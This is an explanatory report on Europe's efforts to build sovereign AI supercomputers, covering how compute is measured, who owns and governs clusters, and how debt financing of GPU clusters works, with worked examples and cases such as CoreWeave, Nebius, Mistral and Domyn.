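# Sovereign AI Compute in Europe: Debt-Financed Supercomputers, Their Risks and the Case for Public Governance

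## What sovereign AI compute is, and why Europe is building it

Sovereign AI compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence that a country or its firms can keep using on their own terms, even if foreign governments or suppliers object. Europe has little of it. American companies hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), and only about 5% of the world's AI compute is in Europe. EU institutions, national governments and private companies are now building AI supercomputers to reduce this dependence. Private builders pay for much of the work with borrowed money, so the dispute over technology policy now also involves credit.

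### Chips, clusters and how to count them

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, chips built to do the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's output fits a mass of examples. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the numbers to answer requests without changing them. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerator chips running for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together and connect them with very fast cables to form an AI supercomputer, or cluster. Inference takes far fewer chips per request, and an operator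 can spread the requests over many sites.

The simplest measure of a cluster's size is the number of chips it contains. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that an AI gigafactory, a very large and mainly privately financed site that the EU wants to support, must have at least 100,000 chips. Because a new chip does several times the work of an old one, analysts often convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022. AK Wien's *A Critical Appraisal of the EU AI Compute Strategy* (2026) puts the EU's smaller "AI Factories" at up to 25,000 H100 equivalents each.

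Engineers also measure computing power in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Mimer, a machine planned for Linköping in Sweden, will have 400 Nvidia GPUs and deliver up to 4 exaflops in training and about 7 in running models, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*. The second number is higher because a finished model can run on less precise arithmetic, which the chips do faster. AI exaflops are not comparable with those in the traditional rankings of scientific supercomputers, which use much more precise arithmetic. Germany's Jupiter, Europe's first "exascale" machine, reached an exaflop using that more precise arithmetic.

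Forecasters and governments mostly use a third measure, electrical power. A site's electricity supply limits how much compute it can run, according to the glossary in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*. Planners also know the size of a grid connection long before anyone has chosen the chips. A big cluster draws hundreds of megawatts at a single site, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, compared the first 240 megawatts of a data centre planned near Rostock with the average consumption of about 600,000 households.

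Power is still a rough measure of compute, because chips differ in how much they compute per watt. *Compute Forecast* (2026), from Europe 2031, a project that sketches how AI could change Europe's position in the world by 2031, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents. This difference matters less when comparing Europe with the United States, because both buy the same hardware.

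### Who runs the machines

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They own data centres on several continents and sell computing together with storage, databases and hundreds of other services. Neoclouds are newer companies that offer a narrower range of services. They buy accelerators, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. Many started as cryptocurrency miners and converted their data halls to GPUs. Bertelsmann Stiftung credits them with flexible contracts and quick deployment. Customers can rent chips by the minute or hour (The Next Web, 2026) or reserve a whole cluster for years.

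Both often rent space from a landlord, a property company that owns only the land, the building, the cooling and the grid connection, while the tenant brings the chips. The building can serve several generations of accelerators, but the company that owns the chips must earn back their price before better ones arrive. A single site may hold a landlord's building, a neocloud's chips and a hyperscaler's workload, and news reports often credit all of it to the best-known company.

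Universities and state research bodies host public supercomputing centres, and users typically apply for time instead of buying it. Much of the money in Europe flows through EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that the EU and participating states use to buy and run supercomputers. It now backs 19 AI Factories, centres that offer researchers and firms access and support. Some commercial work has started on these machines. Mistral, the leading European developer of AI models, built its early model Mistral 7B on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, according to S&P Global (2025). In the same article, Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, says that software is much easier to move around in a hyperscaler's cloud and that supercomputers become a bottleneck.

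### Equity and debt

Private builders raise money from owners, as equity, and from lenders, as debt. The company must repay lenders with interest on fixed dates, whether or not the machines bring in income, and the owners keep whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Suppose a cluster costs €100 million, of which the owners put in €20 million and lenders €80 million. Its leverage, the share paid for with debt, is 80%. Leaving interest aside, if the business is later worth €120 million, the owners' stake has doubled to €40 million, but if it is worth €70 million, the owners have lost everything and the lenders are €10 million short. More debt therefore raises the owners' return in good times, but a smaller fall in income can then cause default. Lenders to AI clusters try to protect themselves with claims on the chips and on customers' contracts.

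### Four levels of sovereignty

A company may call a data centre sovereign and mean only that the building is in Europe. Its location does give local police, courts and grid operators physical power over the site, but the owner and operator decide whom to serve and when to switch off. The owner may also be subject to foreign law. An American court or government department can order an American company to hand over data or stop a service even if the machines are abroad. The data centre also depends on the maker of its chips for replacements and software updates, and the maker's government can restrict exports.

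Mimer passes the first test and fails the last. The table sets it beside an American hyperscaler's data centre on EU soil.

| | Mimer | American hyperscaler's site in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it stand? | Linköping, Sweden | An EU country |
| Who owns and operates it? | EuroHPC owns it, Linköping University hosts it | An American company |
| Whose law reaches it? | Swedish and EU law, plus American export rules for its chips | EU law and, through the owner, American law |
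| Who makes the chips? | Nvidia, an American company | Mostly American companies |

An American export ban would stop Sweden from replacing or adding to the 400 installed GPUs. They would keep running, but the machine would be out of date within a few years. A hyperscaler's service, by contrast, could end on the day of the order.

There is disagreement about how far up these levels Europe should climb. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed that suppliers in critical public contracts use software and hardware made in the EU, The National (2026) reported. Taken literally, that rule would cover chips, and Mimer's would not qualify. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said it concerned only a small part of services, in fields such as defence. RAND, the American research organisation, advised the Commission against pursuing sovereignty across every layer. It recommended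 "strategic indispensability", which means owning enough infrastructure that others need so that the EU can negotiate continued access to the rest.

### Funding, ownership and governance

Public funding, public ownership and public governance are often treated as the same thing, but a project can easily have one without the others. Public funding means that taxpayers' money goes into a project as a grant, loan, guarantee or purchase. Public ownership means that a public body owns the machine and bears the loss as its value falls with age. Public governance means that the public has a binding say over who may use the compute, for what and at what price, whoever owns the machine.

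The planned gigafactories would have public funding but little public ownership. By Stan's account, public bodies would supply about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion. Mimer has both public funding and public ownership. Public governance requires neither, since a law or licence can bind a purely private operator and a grant agreement can bind a subsidised one. Kapoor argues that where public money pays for computing, the terms should give researchers and smaller firms access and require developers to help pay for the grid. A state could also own a cluster outright but lease all of it to one company for ten years without conditions, and it would then have no more say over the cluster's use than over any other tenant's business.

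The sum of public money in an official announcement shows how much risk taxpayers have taken on. To see how much control they got in return, one has to read the contract.

### Europe's share of world compute

Most estimates put Europe at about 5% of world AI compute. Europe 2031, which includes Britain and Norway in its figures, estimates roughly that share, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It counts known projects totalling around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with a world total of about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year (the dates differ, so these two figures can't be used to calculate the share). The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the EU alone at about 5% and the United States at almost 75%. Both estimates are very approximate, since they give the same share for Europe even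 though they cover different territories.

Building more capacity will not by itself raise Europe's share of the world total. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, about ten times today's, and that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% as world capacity grows to around 370 gigawatts. These figures rest on announcements, and companies announce more than they build, so the direction of the projections is more reliable than their size. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) examined the 101 publicly known projects and found that the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations would noticeably reduce the total. It also warned that the list may count some sites twice. Its figure for France, 2.4 gigawatts or 35.3% of the continent's total, implies about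 7 gigawatts for Europe, which does not match the 21 in Europe 2031.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former Siemens chairman and now the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint on 30 November 2026. One of its ten initiatives would raise Europe's share of the world's compute capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The share is now under 5%, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish newspaper report. The Commission has said only that it will review the recommendations, so the target is not yet EU policy. A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same target in September, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026).

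A target set as a share of world capacity is demanding because the total keeps growing. The Commission's earlier goal was to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, not only for AI, within five to seven years. A region that tripled its AI capacity while the world's grew tenfold would lose more than two thirds of its share. For this reason, RAND urged the EU to set its targets as a percentage of world capacity. A 15% share of the total that Europe 2031 projects for 2031 would be about 55 gigawatts, more than two and a half times what European builders have planned. Factories already make accelerators at close to full capacity, so the forecast assumes that most of Europe's extra ten percentage points would come from the United States, whose share would fall by about nine.

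### The reasons for building

Among the reasons for building sovereign compute, security gained the most force in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled them worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The government soon relented, and access returned from 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). In AI World's view, the episode made Europe's dependence painfully clear. But it is weaker evidence for building compute than it first appears, because the order cut off models, and a European cluster would not have brought them back. Having their own machines would have helped Europeans only if they also had a good model to run on them.

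The industrial argument is about income and growth. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, and that using it to power the newest AI chips would bring in about $8,540 in rent at Amazon's list prices. That is revenue, not profit, because the operator still has to pay for the chips, the building and the staff. Large customers also pay less than list price, and much of the money goes straight to the American firm that made the chips. A more modest argument is that European companies need more computing capacity than they can find locally. Synthesia told S&P Global that it sometimes uses data centres in the United States because Europe doesn't have enough capacity.

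Researchers also need compute for work, such as climate modelling and drug discovery, that may never pay commercial rates. This is a good reason to build public machines, but those machines are small. Mimer has 400 GPUs, less than half a percent of the number in one gigafactory, and university science could not plausibly require 15% of the world's accelerators.

A share target most directly serves bargaining power. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to models if it holds a meaningful part of the world's compute. Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, aim for guaranteed access to the most capable AI and focus on securing it from foreign developers, because a successful European rival would be extremely expensive. On this reasoning, an American-owned data centre in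 Norway or Portugal is useful because its owner would have something to lose in a dispute. Europe 2031 expects part of the increase to come from American companies investing in Europe. Europe could therefore reach 15% with machines that pass only the first of the four tests, so meeting the target would not necessarily provide the compute Europe wants for security.

AK Wien asks in its title where the demand is, an objection that applies to all of this. If European firms do not want the computing time, the machines will stand idle whoever owns them.

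People who agree that Europe needs more compute disagree about who should build it. Some think private companies should borrow and build, because they move fastest and because investors who risk their own money have reason to judge demand carefully. Others would also have private companies build, but want governments to promise in advance to buy computing time, so that lenders can count on a dependable customer. A third group wants public bodies to build and own the machines, or at least set binding rules for their use, so that access does not depend on what a lender or shareholder needs. A fourth thinks Europe should rent its compute, leave others to own chips that age quickly, and spend the money on models and applications instead.

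## How a loan for an AI supercomputer works

Private companies that borrow to build AI supercomputers mostly use a loan that pays for a batch of chips and is repaid from the rent those chips earn. Two American investment firms, Magnetar and Blackstone, wrote an early version for the neocloud CoreWeave in 2023, and every later deal follows their design, according to *How the GPU Became Collateral*, a history by the venture capital firm Wing. CoreWeave is American, but it publishes its loan terms in detail, and Nebius, Europe's largest neocloud, borrowed in much the same way in July 2026.

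### The steps of a deal

The neocloud first sets up a separate company, a special-purpose vehicle, which owns the chips and does no other business. CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC is the borrower for the $3.1 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in May 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The separation protects the lenders because, if the parent company goes bankrupt, its other creditors have no direct claim on the vehicle's chips. It also protects the parent if the loan is non-recourse, which means the lenders can claim only what the vehicle owns and the parent loses no more than it put in. CoreWeave did not get that protection for the May loan because it had to guarantee the whole amount.

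The vehicle also needs an offtake contract, in which a customer commits in advance to buy computing time. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) mentions such agreements behind a loan CoreWeave took in August. According to The National Law Review, lenders examine the customer's credit, its rights to end or transfer the contract, and what happens if a party changes owner. These clauses matter as much as the contract's headline value, because if a customer can leave a five-year contract at three months' notice, a cautious lender will count on only three months' rent.

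Chips arrive in batches, so the vehicle uses a delayed-draw loan, which lets it borrow as they are installed, as Friedman explains in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*. CoreWeave could draw on the May loan until September 2026 and paid 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. Suppose a builder needs half of a €900 million loan now and the other half in six months. Borrowing it all now at 8% would cost €18 million in interest on the half not yet needed, whereas the fee for leaving that half undrawn would be just over €1 million. Lenders can also hold money back as a precaution. Converge Digest reported that CoreWeave could initially draw about $7.5 billion of an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, and the rest only as the assets stabilised.

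In return, the lenders take collateral, meaning property or contracts that they may seize if the borrower does not pay. The vehicle pledges nearly everything it has, including the chips and the customer's contract, and its owner pledges the shares in the vehicle. Second-hand chips in a warehouse earn nothing, but a lender who takes over the whole vehicle through its shares gets a working cluster with a customer, and can hire another company to run it. BCLP (2026), a law firm, says lenders will need the right to step in and replace the operator, along with access to the software and data. Under German rules, ownership of the chips generally depends on the law of the place where they are, according to Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*, so a lender to a Dutch vehicle with chips in Frankfurt has to check German law.

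Once the cluster is running, its rent goes into an account that the lender controls. In the structure that Gasteiz Research describes in *Financing Small AI Data Centers*, the money first covers operating costs such as power, then debt service, which is the interest and principal due in that period, then reserves, and finally payments to the owners. Power comes before debt service because a cluster without power earns no rent. Some lenders also demand a cash sweep, which uses surplus cash to repay the loan early. Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025) lists sweeps among the protections in loans to the parent companies of data-centre projects, along with limits on payments to owners and a veto over changes to important contracts.

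### An illustrative cluster

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real project. A company builds a cluster of 20,000 accelerators for €1,000 million in total, or €50,000 per accelerator. The owners put in €100 million and borrow €900 million at 8%, to repay in five equal yearly payments. The standard formula for such a payment is:

payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

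With these numbers, the annual payment is about €225 million. In the first year, €72 million of that is interest and €153 million repays principal. By the fifth year, interest is down to €17 million because the company owes much less.

The operator rents out each accelerator for €2.50 an hour and sells 80% of the available hours. Annual revenue is therefore 20,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × €2.50, or about €350 million. After €70 million of operating costs, €280 million is left. Dividing this by the year's debt service gives the coverage ratio, which is about 1.24 here. If the ratio is below one, the project cannot make its payments from that year's income.

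The table compares this cluster with an identical one whose owners paid for half of it themselves.

| | €900 million borrowed | €500 million borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | €100 million | €500 million |
| Yearly debt service | €225 million | €125 million |
| Coverage ratio | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| Cash left for owners each year | €55 million | €155 million |
| That cash as a share of the owners' money | 55% | 31% |
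| Fall in revenue that brings coverage down to one | 16% | 44% |
| Hourly price at that point, with 80% of hours sold | €2.11 | €1.39 |

If the hourly price drops to €2.00, the company with €900 million of debt is about €15 million short each year, while the company with €500 million still has 1.68 times what it owes each year. But as long as the price stays at €2.50, the owners who borrowed more get back over half their stake every year. This is cash, not profit, because the chips are losing value. Owners therefore have a good reason to borrow as much as they can, and it's largely up to the lenders to set the limit.

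### Covenants

Lenders set that limit partly through covenants, which are conditions that the borrower must meet for the life of the loan. A borrower that breaks one can be in default even if it has never missed a payment. CoreWeave's May loan requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.35, starting no later than the first full month after September 2026. The illustrative cluster, with a ratio of 1.24, would fail that test even though it can pay everything it owes. To pass, it could borrow at most about €830 million. Nebius's July loan requires a ratio of only 1.15, which would allow the cluster to borrow about €970 million.

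Loan agreements often contain other conditions. Some require the borrower to hold a minimum amount of cash. According to an amendment published by Boardroom Alpha, CoreWeave's loan for a contract with OpenAI also has a "contract realization ratio", which tracks what the borrower has billed and received. The May loan counts certain adverse events affecting its main customer contracts as defaults, so the lenders can act when a customer gets into trouble, before it stops paying.

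In practice lenders may prefer to renegotiate. On 31 December 2025 CoreWeave and its lenders changed the terms of the OpenAI loan to fit the delivery schedule. They lowered the minimum cash requirement to $100 million for part of 2026, postponed the first coverage test and let the company repair any breach before late October 2026 by adding equity as often as needed, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026). The filing quoted by iTiger sets the first coverage test for 31 October 2027, more than two years after the original agreement. Lenders had little to gain from seizing a half-finished cluster, so the covenant mainly gave them a say in what happened next. A required ratio of 1.35 does not guarantee that the project earns that much.

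### Why a strong tenant makes debt cheaper

Most of these loans have a floating interest rate, which is the sum of a benchmark that moves with the market and a fixed margin. Dollar loans use SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, which reflects the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds. If the benchmark rises by one percentage point, a company that owes €900 million pays €9 million more in interest that year, while the customer's rent usually stays the same. Borrowers can avoid this risk by fixing the rate, as CoreWeave did at about 5.9% for part of its March loan.

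The margin is what lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid. CoreWeave has taken out several loans for similar chips serving different customers, and the margins differ widely.

| Borrower and date | Amount | Customers behind the loan | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | 4.00 points |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points |
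| CoreWeave, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.50 points |
| Nebius, July 2026 | $775 million | One investment-grade company | 2.50 points |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | AI, financial and technology companies | 5.50 points |

An investment-grade rating means that a rating agency considers default unlikely. The March loan got one because it is backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Moody's rated the March loan A3 and later rated the May loan Ba2, which is five steps lower and below investment grade. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* gives the terms of the 2025 loan for OpenAI. That loan's margin falls between those of the March and May loans.

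More than the tenant changed, so this was not the controlled experiment Wing calls it. The August loan lasts about five years while its customer contracts average three, and the market had turned against CoreWeave. The Energy Mag reports that CoreWeave first offered a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points but had to raise it to 5.5, and that a discount under discussion would give it only 97 cents for every dollar it must repay. The March and May loans make a better comparison. Lenders charged half as much in March, even though that loan was non-recourse and CoreWeave guaranteed the one in May. They evidently trusted Meta's contract more than two weaker customers' contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee combined.

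Meta can pay its rent out of advertising income even if its AI projects disappoint, so the lenders probably won't have to sell any used chips. A young AI company may need to raise new money every year to pay its suppliers. To borrow this way, developers such as France's Mistral or Italy's Domyn would have to find a tenant like Meta or accept a higher rate.

For the illustrative cluster, a higher interest rate raises debt service only modestly. With a benchmark rate of 4.3%, annual debt service is about €217 million at a margin of 2.25 percentage points and about €236 million at a margin of 5.5 points. Coverage falls from 1.29 to 1.19. The €19 million difference is about what the company would lose if its rent fell by 5.5%. A strong tenant helps mainly because it is more likely to pay the rent, and secondarily because it lowers the interest rate. However, the neocloud can earn less from such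 a tenant. CoreWeave says that shorter contracts, which corporate customers favour, can command higher prices.

### Nebius and Lambda

Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, announced its first secured loan on 17 July 2026. The loan is for about $775 million, is due on 31 October 2030 and carries interest at SOFR plus 2.50%. In *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, Stanciuc (2026) estimated that this rate came to roughly 6.8% at the time. The collateral is chips that Nebius had already installed and income from a contract with an investment-grade customer, so the lenders did not take the risk of late delivery that troubled CoreWeave's lenders. According to Nebius (2026), the Japanese bank MUFG arranged the loan, and ABN AMRO, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Crédit Agricole and ING took part.

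The two borrowers are in Delaware and Finland. Their parent company has not guaranteed the debt in full, according to The Energy Mag. The parent is responsible for specified "bad acts" by the borrowers and for some management and hosting work that other Nebius companies must do. If the customer stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to cover the debt, the lenders would generally have no claim on the rest of the group.

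Nebius says the loan and the customer's payments together cover more than 100% of the cost of deploying the chips, although the loan alone need not exceed that cost. The company can therefore spend the loan on something else, and it plans to build capacity for AI start-ups and other businesses. A contract with a very safe customer is helping to pay for machines whose customers may be much less safe. Nebius's shareholders carry most of the additional risk, because the lenders' claim is on the older chips.

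Nebius has not named the customer. Stanciuc thinks it is Microsoft, which has a five-year contract with Nebius worth $17.4 billion or $19.4 billion, depending on the report. Nebius supplies the computing for that contract from a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. If this is the contract behind the loan, European banks are lending to a European company so that it can serve an American customer from the United States. That may be good business, but it adds no compute in Europe unless Nebius spends the proceeds there.

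The loan is also small beside the rest of Nebius's debt. The company raised $4.34 billion in March from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares under certain conditions, and later sold another $5.75 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The notes pay between 0.5% and 4.5%, less than the secured loan, because buyers also hope to gain from a rising share price. Nebius could borrow far more against its chips, since it has over $40 billion of further contracts with investment-grade customers and calls the July loan a repeatable framework.

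Lambda, an American neocloud, raised about $1 billion in August 2026 to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease. JPMorgan placed the debt privately with investors, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc observes that Lambda is borrowing against Microsoft's willingness to keep paying, and that Microsoft gets the compute without the debt. Two weeks earlier, Lambda had borrowed $917 million against a contract with Nvidia, which also supplies and invests in Lambda.

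The Microsoft debt has a short term, which limits how much value the chips can lose before the debt is due. But Lambda must either repay it quickly out of the rent or find a new lender.

### Loan term and refinancing

AI hardware has a useful life of four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Lenders want their money back within that time, and preferably before the customer's contract ends. Wing says the founding idea of these loans is that the borrower repays everything before anyone has to sell a used chip.

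Earlier loans relied on contracts that ran at least as long as the debt, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) notes, but CoreWeave's August loan has two years left when the average contract ends. In the illustrative cluster, the company would still owe €402 million after three years, 45% of what it borrowed. It would have to renew the contracts or find new tenants, and would need rents of at least €2.11 an hour to keep up its payments. If newer chips had pushed rents below that by then, they would not cover the payments, even though every original customer had paid in full.

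A borrower that leaves much of the principal to the end takes on refinancing risk, the chance that it can't find a new loan to replace the old one. Suppose the illustrative company paid only interest for five years. Its debt service would be €72 million a year and its coverage ratio 3.9, which looks extremely safe. But at the end it would still owe the whole €900 million, and its 20,000 accelerators would be five years old. A lender therefore has to look at the repayment schedule as well as the coverage ratio.

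Refinancing can fail for reasons unrelated to the project. Hyperscalers often finance data centres through a separate vehicle, in which they hold a minority stake and from which they lease capacity (BIS, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, 2026). Private credit funds and other institutional investors provide the debt. The BIS, a bank for central banks, warns that these investors may pull back when markets turn, which could make it hard for the vehicles to refinance. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a growing share of AI infrastructure.

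### Residual value guarantees

Residual value is what a chip or building is worth when its loan or contract ends. A residual value guarantee is another company's promise to compensate the lenders if that value is too low to cover the remaining debt. The Business Times' *US$70 billion in 'phantom liabilities'* (2026) describes how it typically works. A vehicle borrows to buy chips, and a customer's payments service the debt. If the customer stops paying, the vehicle leases the chips to someone else or sells them. The guarantor pays only if that doesn't raise enough to cover the debt.

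In the illustrative case, suppose the customer defaults after three years, when the company owes €402 million, and the chips sell for €250 million. A full guarantee would cost the guarantor €152 million. If the default came a year later, the company would owe €209 million, and the same sale would more than repay it. Defenders of these guarantees point out that the possible cost falls each year as the debt shrinks. They also expect demand for chips to exceed supply for years and argue that the guarantors have enough cash to absorb a loss.

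The same event can cause both the default and the low price. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, many customers would leave and many lenders would be selling similar chips at the same time, so a company that had guaranteed several clusters might have to pay for all of them at once. Guarantors generally do not show this risk as debt. Meta recorded no liability for its guarantees, which Shaping Tomorrow puts at $28 billion, because it considered payment "not probable".

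The terms of these guarantees vary widely. Meta has guaranteed its own data centres and would have to pay only if it chose to leave them early. Broadcom, a chip supplier, has guaranteed debt for chips that Anthropic uses, so its liability depends on what another company does. Nvidia has said it may offer similar support. According to Clifford Chance, Google has instead backed the lease payments of Fluidstack, a neocloud. This protects the landlord's rent but not the chips' resale value.

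### Loans on chips and loans on buildings

An ordinary data-centre loan has many of the same features, including a creditworthy tenant and a long lease. The main difference is that its collateral lasts for decades. A developer typically takes out a construction loan and refinances it once the building is finished and the riskiest part is over. The new money may come from private lenders or from securities that pass the rent on to investors. Those lenders can reasonably expect the property to be worth something in fifteen years, even if the first tenant leaves.

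A loan for a longer-lived asset can be repaid over more years, which makes the yearly payments much smaller. A €900 million loan at 8% costs about €92 million a year over twenty years, compared with €225 million over five. Cutting the interest rate on the five-year loan from 8% to 4% would reduce the payment only to about €202 million. The short life of the chips therefore strains a cluster's income far more than the interest rate does.

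A building's owner gets lower payments but has to keep it let for longer. If a neocloud rents its space, the site may carry both kinds of debt, and the same customer's payments ultimately support both. The neocloud's rent is an operating cost, so the neocloud normally pays it out of the cluster's income before paying the chip lenders.

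## The case for private builders who borrow

Founders, suppliers and bankers argue that private builders can raise more money than governments and spend it sooner, and that lenders will turn down a bad plan. A founder who borrows also keeps control of the company. Some add that banks, drug companies and governments want their own AI models, and that a developer with its own supercomputer can best supply them. Most of the evidence for and against these arguments comes from two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Domyn in Milan, which borrowed heavily to buy chips in 2026.

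### Speed and size

Mistral chose a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, in February 2025 and expected to open it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz. That is about fifteen months from choosing a site to running 13,800 chips. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, assembles parts of a data centre in a factory, and its regional president Karsten Winther told NVIDIA that this cuts deployment time by up to 50%. Vertiv and NVIDIA both sell the equipment, so 50% is probably the best case.

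To fill the site, Mistral borrowed $830 million, a little over €700 million, from seven banks. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer that EuroHPC ordered for Finland in August, costs €388 million. EuroHPC and six countries are sharing the cost. Both projects therefore had to satisfy seven funders, but the private one raised nearly twice as much. Some private loans are larger still. The neocloud Nscale borrowed $1.4 billion against its GPUs, according to Fortune (2026).

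### Lenders as judges of the plan

A bank that could lose money has good reason to ask who will use the machine. Mistral's loan is "limited recourse", which means the lenders have only restricted claims on the parent company. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, says the deal is Europe's first such financing of GPU infrastructure and required careful risk analysis. Samuel Bordeleau, who led the firm's team, called it "a new and scalable funding model".

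But the banks only have to decide whether they will get their money back, not whether Europe needs the machine. Gide, Mistral's own law firm, says some of the capacity will go to Nvidia, which sold Mistral the chips and owns shares in the company. Having Nvidia as a customer reassures lenders, because Nvidia can certainly pay, but is poor evidence that European firms want the compute.

The lenders were not entirely independent or private. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists BNP Paribas and Bpifrance among the company's existing shareholders, so they gain from Mistral's growth as well as from the interest. The Energy Mag's *Mistral AI Secures $830 Million Debt Deal for France AI Data Center* (2026) identifies Bpifrance as France's public investment bank. The other five lenders were Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. Commercial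 banks with no shares in Mistral also joined the deal, which is some evidence that the plan could withstand outside scrutiny.

### Keeping control of the company

Borrowing lets a company buy chips without giving up ownership. If a company worth €1 billion raises another €900 million by selling new shares, the buyers will own 47% of it for good. If it borrows the money, the founders keep their whole stake, and the lenders have no claim on the company once it has repaid them. Core42, a cloud company owned by the Abu Dhabi group G42, arranged $550 million from HSBC for projects in the United States and Europe. *Core42 raises $550 million to scale global AI infrastructure* (Alsop, 2026) reports that the company described the money as "non-equity dilutive".

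Polarise, a small neocloud in Düsseldorf, went further and replaced a planned sale of shares with debt. The investment group SWI had agreed to buy a majority of the company, but in August 2026 the two sides turned that agreement into a loan of up to a "high double-digit million-euro amount", Polarise (2026) announced. The founders therefore kept control of the company. Polarise did not explain the change, and it may have suited SWI at least as well, since lenders are paid before shareholders.

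The loan will cover only a small part of Polarise's planned expansion. The company has sites in Oslo and Munich and plans another in Amberg, Bavaria, starting at 65 megawatts. Mistral borrowed roughly $19 million per megawatt. At that rate, Polarise would need to borrow more than $1.2 billion for Amberg's chips. It says it is still talking to other investors.

Founders who borrow also keep control only while the company meets the loan terms. The covenants and share pledges described earlier let lenders veto decisions or take over the borrowing company, and lenders are most likely to use those powers when the founders are short of money.

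### Customers who want to own their models

Uljan Sharka, Domyn's founder and chief executive, bases his case on customers in regulated industries. A bank that trains a model on its own records cannot easily get that information out again. Sharka compares it to "putting sugar in a cake" (Sergie, 2026, *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future*). If the supplier owns the finished model, the bank has in effect given away some of its data. Domyn therefore gives customers the code and lets them continue the training themselves. It offers models with 10 billion and 260 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Sharka says a model trained on one industry's information can outperform a bigger general one.

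This is a good reason for a bank to want its own model, but a weaker reason for Domyn to own a supercomputer. Domyn's *Transforming enterprises into AI organizations* says customers can run its software inside their own secure premises, cut off from outside networks. A customer that does so pays Domyn for software but may never rent time on its supercomputer. The customers who care most about control could therefore contribute least to repaying the loan. Domyn also distributes its models through Microsoft's Foundry platform, where customers can use them without Domyn's hardware.

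Sharka answers that supercomputers will determine how large Domyn can become, so it has to build them. He also expects future AI designs to need less centralised computing, which would let companies compete with smaller data centres. That would help Domyn's customers but hurt anyone who had already borrowed for a large cluster.

### Mistral's loan and what followed

Mistral used to run its models on machines belonging to Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix that building in Europe was "critical to empower our customers". The March 2026 loan was the company's first debt. Gide says it has two parts, of about $720 million and about €94 million, but neither law firm gives the interest rate or the repayment date.

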